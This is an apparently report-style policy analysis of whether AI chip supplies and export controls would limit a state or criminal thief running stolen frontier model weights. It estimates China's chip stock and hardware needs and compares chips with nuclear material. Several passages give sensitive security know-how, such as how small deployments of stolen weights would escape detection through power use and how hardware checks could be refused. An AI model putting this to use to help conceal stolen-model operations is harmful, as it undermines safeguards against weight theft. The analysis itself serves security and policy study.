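Most AI software was written for NVIDIA's chips. Moving a model to another maker's chips means replacing many kernels, and the first version may be slow. Models can run slowly even when moved between generations of NVIDIA chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that K3 performed poorly on NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, which include the H200. It attributed this to the model's size and to a lack of kernels tuned for those chips.

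AMD wrote the necessary software for its own chips. At some response times, K3 gave more performance per dollar on AMD's MI355X than on NVIDIA's GB300. But AMD is a large chip maker working on a public model, so a small team with a stolen model might take longer to do the same.

Huawei's chips matter more to a thief in China, because American export controls do not stop Huawei from selling them there. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model on Huawei hardware, describes a setup of four Atlas 800 A3 machines, each with 16 processors as the software counts them, for a total of 64. The weights take up 1.49 terabytes after conversion to a different four-bit format. Each processor has 64 GB of memory, so 24 would be enough to hold the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K2.5* describes running that smaller model on a single machine with 16 processors.

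Some Chinese developers now prepare their models for domestic chips before release. When DeepSeek published its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, the software already supported chips from Huawei and two other Chinese makers, Cambricon and Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*.

These examples are good evidence that a thief could run a large model without American chips. They are weaker evidence about how well it would run, because setup instructions do not show how much text the model produces per second or how often it fails. If a Huawei processor produced text a third as fast as a B200, 5,000 agents would need 1,500 to 15,000 processors instead of 500 to 5,000. The difference would hardly affect someone running one copy, but it could make a large service impractical.

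### Tying weights to approved hardware

The developer of a closed model could try to make its weights usable only on particular chips. It would encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that could prove it was on an approved list. The chip would decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the chip's owner could not read. Someone who copied the encrypted file would have neither the key nor a chip able to obtain it, even if they owned many ordinary accelerators.

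This would create a new production chokepoint, and the developer could withhold the input from everyone it had not approved. But the developer would have to protect every copy of the weights, including backups and the copies researchers use, because a single unencrypted copy would run on any suitable chip. The chip's protected area would also have to resist a government that could buy an approved chip and take it apart in a laboratory.

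For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research which security measures were most important. Confidential computing, which protects weights and other data inside a chip while it is working, came fourth. NVIDIA's H100 already offers a form of it, but that does not by itself prevent an unencrypted copy from running elsewhere. A tamper-proof module for storing and protecting weights came eighth, and the paper says engineers still have to design and build it. The rankings reflect the experts' priorities and don't establish whether either measure would stop a capable thief. Neither would help with weights that have already been stolen unencrypted.

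## Counting the AI chips a thief could use

Once a thief has unencrypted weights, the number of copies he can run depends on how many chips he can get. A thief working for a government might be able to use a large share of the country's chips. China is the best-documented case, so the estimates here count all the AI chips that Chinese organisations own or rent, whatever they now use them for.

Researchers add up different chips by comparing each with NVIDIA's H100. The B200 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The latest estimates cover chips that China obtained up to about the end of 2025. They come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, and *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI.

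| Source of chips | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Estimate by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk | Sales data and company filings |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI | Simulation based on indictments and press reports |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk | Shipments and published specifications |
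| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk | Simulation based on known data centres |

These add up to about 3 million, of which 2 million are in China. ChinaTalk's own total is slightly lower, at 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), because it uses a lower figure for smuggling. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total. That gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk is confident only that it is right to within a factor of ten.

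H100-equivalents measure arithmetic power, which matters more for training a model than for running one. China bought about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20 chips, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because each has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic power. The H20 also has very fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 at running models. So the table may understate how much China could do with a stolen model.

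### American rules and what NVIDIA shipped

The sales figures in this list come from ChinaTalk, and the terms for the H200 from Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA designs the A800 and H800, with slower connections that keep them within the limits, and sells China about 240,000 of them in a year.
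- **October 2023:** Commerce restricts those chips too. NVIDIA replaces them with the H20.
- **December 2024:** Commerce bans sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in most leading AI chips.
- **April 2025:** Commerce requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop. It lifts the restriction in July, but China then restricts imports.
- **December 2025:** President Trump says that NVIDIA may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.
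- **January 2026:** Commerce begins reviewing H200 applications case by case. Shipments to China cannot exceed half of what American customers receive, and the chips carry a 25 percent tariff.
- **November 2026:** Commerce issues an interim rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using NVIDIA's chips in overseas data centres.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that the January rule could let China acquire computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, a total that includes a similar AMD chip (CNAS, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries that China approved came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under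 case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. On 17 November NVIDIA announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that NVIDIA had sold China $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping.

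These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of what such chips normally sell for. NVIDIA may have booked some sales in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. If the Hong Kong figure is right, the chips there would more than double China's lawful stock, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. Beijing kept them out to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and could presumably admit them if it wanted them for a stolen model.

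Chinese companies have also bought chips that the export rules do not cover. 80,000 Hours, a charity that publishes on the risks of AI, says they bought more than a million NVIDIA graphics cards in 2026. These cards, which people normally use for gaming and design, fall just under the export limits.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it added up allegations that chips had left lawful supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After discounting doubtful cases and allowing for undetected ones, it got 530,000. Second, it estimated how many vendors sold smuggled chips in China and how many chips each sold, which gave 700,000. It combined the two results to get the estimate of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI assumed could be anywhere from 10 to 80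 percent.

Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have imported chips equivalent to another 111,000 H100s that are not in its data centres. Neither case is proven, and in the Supermicro indictment prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

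Trade records suggest that smuggling is large-scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. This suggests that enforcement can work, unless the smugglers changed their routes.

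Smuggled chips may be less useful than legally obtained ones in a large cluster, because NVIDIA will not service them. The lack of service hardly matters for running one copy of a model on 20 chips, since the thief could replace any that broke.

### Chips rented abroad

For years American rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

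ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large-scale training, because of the communication delay. The engineers' trip suggests they can. During training, the chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, so the distance to China need not slow them down.

Moving stolen weights would be even easier, because Kimi K3's weights would fit on a single hard drive. But the thief would be putting them on someone else's machines, where the owner might notice them or a government might order the owner to cut off the thief's access. A state that wanted to hide a theft would probably use chips in its own country.

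The November 2026 rule threatens this source of computing power. According to The Straits Times, it limits chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If the rule applies only to new sales, it will have less effect on data centres that already have their chips.

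The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, which the United States has never allowed NVIDIA to sell to China. The patterns cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them lawfully.

### What limits Chinese chips

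Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, which it calls Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is almost as much as ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese makers up to about the end of 2025, but less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA.

Huawei depends on SMIC to make its processors, so one limit on how many it can get is SMIC's yield, the share of silicon pieces that work. A larger piece is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall at random, the chance that a piece of area A has none is e^(−AD), where D is the average number of flaws per unit area. Huawei's 910C uses two pieces of about 6.65 square centimetres each, while the newer 950 uses two of about 4. If there is one flaw per 5 square centimetres on average, which is a guess, 26 percent of the larger pieces would work and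 45 percent of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve yield, accepting somewhat lower performance.

SMIC nevertheless seems able to make enough of these processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions a year if it used all its advanced-chip capacity for them. The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 ban, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

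Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production shows the effect of the shortage:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

The chips with slower memory are better at processing a user's question than at generating the answer, because generating it depends more on memory speed. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

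The gap between the best American chips and Huawei's is also growing. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the American chips are about five times as powerful and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI gives almost the same figure for 2027. Both projections rely on the chipmakers' published plans, so their agreement does not show that Huawei will keep to its schedule.

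Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's, which has caused trouble, especially in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to NVIDIA's. Running a finished model is easier, as published guides to running Kimi models on Huawei hardware suggest.

### Whether the United States has sixteen times as much

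80,000 Hours writes that the United States has "roughly 16 times China's AI computing power", but does not name a source. The ratio depends on what one counts.

The claim may come from figures on ownership, which give a similar number. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. The ratio is about 14, and including other American owners would bring it closer to 16.

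Counting chips by location gives a much smaller ratio. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. It put 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Counting rented chips abroad would reduce the ratio further.

The U.S. advantage is much larger in new production. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that if China received no exported or smuggled chips, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of the H200 to China would have cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

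The sixteenfold claim is therefore reasonable as a comparison of the chips each country's companies own, but it understates how many a Chinese thief could use. Even an accurate ratio would be little help in judging whether the thief had enough, because running a stolen model takes fewer chips than the Americans have.

### What China's chips could run

The table compares the 2 million H100-equivalents in China with the earlier estimates of what a model like Kimi K3 needs. The estimates for agents and a public service came from tests on B200s, so the table shows them multiplied by 2.5 to convert them to H100-equivalents.

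| Use | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the stock in China |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 20 | 0.001 percent |
| 5,000 agents at once | 1,250–12,500 | 0.06–0.6 percent |
| A service for 10 million people a day | 15,000–145,000 | 0.8–7 percent |
| Further training on 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 for 24 days | 0.05 percent |
| Training a new model of the same size | 10,000 for 72 days | 0.5 percent |

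China could run one copy or several thousand agents without much difficulty. Even if its chips produced text at only a tenth of the assumed rate, the agents would need at most about 6 percent of the stock, but the public service might need more than 70 percent. A shortage of chips would therefore restrict a large public service long before it stopped a secret project.

Memory would allow even more copies. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied 650,000 of its 910C chips, each with 128 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of them can hold K3 with room for working data, so all 650,000 could hold about 40,000 copies.

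Most of these chips are already in use, and they belong to many companies. China's main loss from using them for a stolen model would be the work the chips do now. That loss could be small for a company that already serves its own model, because it could load the stolen model instead. The table understates how hard it would be to train a competitive successor, because American developers can spend far more on failed experiments.

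Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. That reasoning is convincing for a task of fixed size, such as running one stolen model, but less so for a race to build the best model, because American developers can apply the same improvements to many more chips.

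A criminal group or a smaller state could also run one copy, since 16 to 20 suitable chips are enough and outsiders can rent that many for about $1,000 a day. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that at most about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide. The United States has not put into effect a 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers. A group with enough money might run hundreds of agents. Running thousands would be harder to hide from the company renting out the chips, and almost no one except a state with large data centres could run a public service for millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models.

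### Known thefts and distillation

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, as Reuters noted in its report on Ro Khanna's letters of September 2026. This is weak evidence that few have happened, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and if he runs the model privately, no suspicious product appears on the market. Google's threat-intelligence group reported the same month that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code, according to CNN.

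Distillation is much better documented. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CNN reports that the agencies called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. They said the companies used networks of intermediaries to get around bans on Chinese users. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed that progress to self-reliance.

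A company that distills a model still has to train its own, whereas someone with stolen weights can run the original immediately. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation is not theft of a model, because the distiller does not break into the developer's systems, though using false accounts to get the model's answers may break other laws.

How much distillation helps is uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites an Institute for Progress estimate that it closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, which would be like having four times as many chips. Sokhansanj doubts that the effect is well established. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

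| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, yet its models were among China's best. This counts against the agencies' claim, at least for DeepSeek, although the company might have distilled other American models more heavily. Anthropic attributes Chinese companies' success to distillation and loopholes in the chip rules, but it competes with those companies and would benefit from tighter controls.

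If distillation works well, a thief gains less by stealing weights, because he can get part of the benefit without breaking in. Stealing the weights would still give him a complete copy of the model, which the developer could not change or switch off.

### Export controls on weights

The United States has also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted access to American chips worldwide. The rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models. Under the earlier assumptions, training a model of K3's size on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of that threshold. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

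In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models. According to a law firm's bulletin that month, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

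A licence requirement cannot stop someone who steals weights, because a thief will not apply for a licence. The requirement can make theft harder by keeping weights out of foreign data centres with poor security. The June order shows that a government can cut off lawful users much faster than it can cut off a thief. Anthropic could disable the models because they ran on computers it controlled, but it would not control the computers running a stolen copy.

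## Comparing AI chips with the earlier inputs

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model, so any remaining control has to work through the chips the thief runs it on. The table applies the seven checks to AI accelerators and four inputs from the historical cases.

| Check | Fissile material (Soviet bomb) | Centrifuge parts (Pakistan, Iran, Libya) | Jet-engine manufacture (China) | Chipmaking equipment (Fujian Jinhua, SMIC) | AI accelerators (stolen weights) |
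|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stolen item need production? | Yes | Yes, first of the machines and then of the uranium | Yes | Yes | No, if the thief also has code to run it |
| How long does the input take? | Four years for the plutonium | About six years in Pakistan, nineteen in Iran | More than 20 years for the Spey | Until 2037–2044 for Chinese EUV machines in large-scale use | No time for one copy; longer for a large service |
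| Are there other routes? | Enriched uranium, which was slower | Many suppliers; a simpler machine | Buying whole engines | Older, second-hand and Chinese machines | Chinese, smuggled and rented chips |
| How much skill is missing? | Reactor building, though not physics | A great deal in Libya, less in North Korea | A great deal | A great deal | Some software engineering |
| How fast does the design age? | Hardly at all | Slowly | Over decades | Within a few years | Probably within months |
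| Who can withhold the input? | The United States and Britain, but only some of the ore | No single country | The few makers of whole engines | A handful of firms; ASML alone for EUV | American and allied firms, but only new or rented chips |
| How long did the effect last? | Probably months, for the ore policy | Years in weak programmes, less in capable ones | Five weeks, for the 2025 engine suspension | Roughly 2 to 6.5 years at Jinhua; an estimated 12–21 years for EUV | Probably no delay for one copy; unknown for a large service |

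The entries for accelerators and EUV machines are partly forecasts, while the others describe what happened. The table leaves out Sinovel, which is the closest match to the last column because it already had access to the machines its stolen software ran on. In the other cases, the thief, or the country behind him, had to learn to make something difficult.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

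Most writers looking for a precedent for controlling AI chips choose fissile material. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling the supply of advanced chips much as governments control nuclear material.

Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They say chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because large clusters are easy to detect, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, chips can be counted, and few firms make them. On the last point, chips look even easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an advanced chip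 depend on a single company. Having fewer makers is a real advantage, since controls on centrifuge parts leaked largely because so many workshops could make the parts.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are hard to make, and that more computing power makes an AI model more capable much as more fissile material makes a bomb more powerful. Sellers would need a licence for each advanced chip, inspectors would check that it was where it should be, and the chip could shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) claims that such built-in security makes AI chips far more manageable than uranium. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear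 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and other "rogue actors". They think it implausible that AI companies could protect their models' weights from a superpower, and expect rival superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. So they are not arguing that chip controls would stop China from using a stolen model.

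### The critics' case

Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI and nuclear weapons both need finite physical inputs. But a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to look for. Peaceful and harmful AI can't be separated this way, because the same chips run both, and a model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent.

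This makes a stolen model hard to find. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Even software that detected training perfectly would not expose a thief who only runs the model. Sixteen chips running stolen weights would look much like sixteen running a similar model that anyone can download.

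AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they can plutonium. It cites large-scale smuggling and predicts that Chinese firms will eventually catch up with the few companies that now dominate chipmaking. This seems too strong, because governments can clearly withhold some of what a country needs to make more chips. Jinhua's toolmakers withdrew within days, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory still limits Huawei's output. The objection is much more convincing for chips that a thief or his government already has.

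The heads of two AI companies have argued the same dispute in cruder terms. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells the chips, called comparisons with atomic bombs stupid because a billion people have NVIDIA's graphics processors. Most of those processors are presumably in ordinary personal computers, which don't have nearly enough memory for a model like Kimi K3. Huang's figure is good evidence that graphics processors have harmless uses, but not that a billion people could run a stolen frontier model.

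Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Weights as the finished material

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A data centre is like an enrichment plant, training is like enrichment, and the trained model is like the enriched uranium.

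On this reading, someone who steals weights has the finished material and can copy it as often as he likes. Sastry and colleagues say that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the public release of a model's weights. Access to bomb designs has often not been enough to build a bomb, whereas someone with moderate skill could use released weights without the computing power it took to train them. A thief could use stolen weights in the same way. Controls modelled on nuclear safeguards could still slow a country that wants to train its own model, but the thief doesn't need to train one.

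The comparison between computing power and a bomb's yield also fails after a theft, because the training that gave the model its abilities is already done. More chips let the thief run more copies, or generate several answers and pick the best, but they do not otherwise make the model more capable.

The chips are also much harder to detect at small scale. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking. At the same rate, 16 chips use about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as twenty American homes. Thousands of agents might need 5,000 chips, which would use about 6 megawatts, and the 58,000 chips at the top of the range for a public service would use about 74. Satellite images and electricity records might therefore reveal a new data centre for a public service, but they would be little help in finding one copy.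 A government could also run thousands of agents in an already known data centre.

Chips that report their location or block unauthorised work would help more, but they are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that older chips without such features would stay in use for years. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to add some features sooner by updating existing chips' built-in software, though a thief who controls his own chips could presumably refuse the update.

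Chatham House suggests also limiting what users can ask a model and at what scale. These limits work only while the developer, or someone cooperating with it, is running the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the United States might keep its lead, at least in the short term, by combining strong chip controls with very strong security for model weights. The combination matters because chip controls help a developer much less once its weights have been stolen.

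### Reusing the same chips

A bomb's fissile material can't be used for anything else while the bomb exists, and it is destroyed when the bomb explodes. A country that wants ten more bombs therefore needs enough material for ten more. Chips can be reused. A thief with 160 chips could run ten copies of a model that needs 16 chips per copy, then delete them and run ten copies of the next model he steals.

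This weakens the chokepoint most for a thief who wants to run only one or a few copies. Once he has the chips, an embargo on new ones will not stop him from using the next stolen model, unless that model is too large to fit on them. If the new model needs three times as much memory, the same 160 chips will hold only three copies.

Being able to reuse chips also helps a thief who wants to run thousands of agents, but he has to find time on them because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, two users cannot use the same computing power at once. A government might interrupt other work for a few weeks to run a large hacking operation, but a public service would occupy tens of thousands of chips indefinitely, so a chip shortage would continue to limit it.

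For training a competitive new model, old chips are still useful but may not be enough, because the thief's rivals keep buying faster ones.

### Falling hardware needs

The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has a physical lower limit, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. As one measure of this, Gomes cites a finding from Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report* that the price of running a model as good as OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He also cites Epoch AI's finding that prices for a given level of performance have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

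These figures are prices, which have probably fallen faster than the number of chips needed. According to the same Stanford report, hardware costs fell by about 30 percent a year. That would roughly halve them over those 23 months, leaving a factor of about 140 in the price drop to explain. Smaller models and better software explain some of that, but suppliers may also have accepted lower profits or used their chips more fully.

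The hardware needed for a given ability falls mostly because newer, smaller models can do the same work. That does not shrink the model a thief has already stolen. Kimi K3's weights will still fill about 1.5 terabytes next year unless someone compresses them further. The thief could distill the stolen model into a smaller one, which would let the same chips run more agents or serve more people. But he would need chips for the training, and the smaller model might be worse at difficult tasks.

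Chip controls therefore become weaker over time for any fixed ability. If the hardware needed fell tenfold a year, a service that needs 50,000 chips today would need 5,000 in a year and 500 in two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that governments may have to monitor ever more computing hardware as dangerous uses require less of it. The weakening matters most when even an old model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon.

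A shortage of chips may still hold back a country that wants to train a leading model. Sastry and colleagues expect the computing needed for such training to keep rising, even as a given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

AI Frontiers notes that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has enormous political effects, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. A stolen model loses much of its advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were already free to download. It is hard to say exactly how long the advantage lasts, and it probably varies by task.

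If a stolen AI model stays useful for a year, a chip shortage that delays a large public service by six months takes away half of that time. China would have lost less than 2 percent of the Spey engine's more than thirty years of usefulness if production had been delayed by six months. Because AI models age quickly, even a short delay helps the defender when the thief needs many more chips than he has. Fast ageing helps little against someone who can start running one copy within days, or who has enough spare chips for thousands of agents.

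A stolen model also stays useful longer for some purposes than for others. A company trying to win customers needs a model about as good as its rivals', but a model that can help make a weapon does not lose that ability when a better one appears. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the public release of such a model's weights potentially much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody could take them back. A model stolen for hacking may fall in between, since defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses it exploits.

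The ageing of a stolen model protects its developer only if the thief cannot steal the next model too. Soviet-bloc chipmakers needed better equipment for each new design they stole, but someone who steals model weights can often run the next model on the same chips. A thief who steals the newest model every six months will never be much more than six months behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that blocking every route a superpower's spies might use could take years of extreme effort. If they are right, developers can rely more on stolen models becoming outdated when the thief is a criminal group that breaks in once than when it is an intelligence service that can keep coming back.
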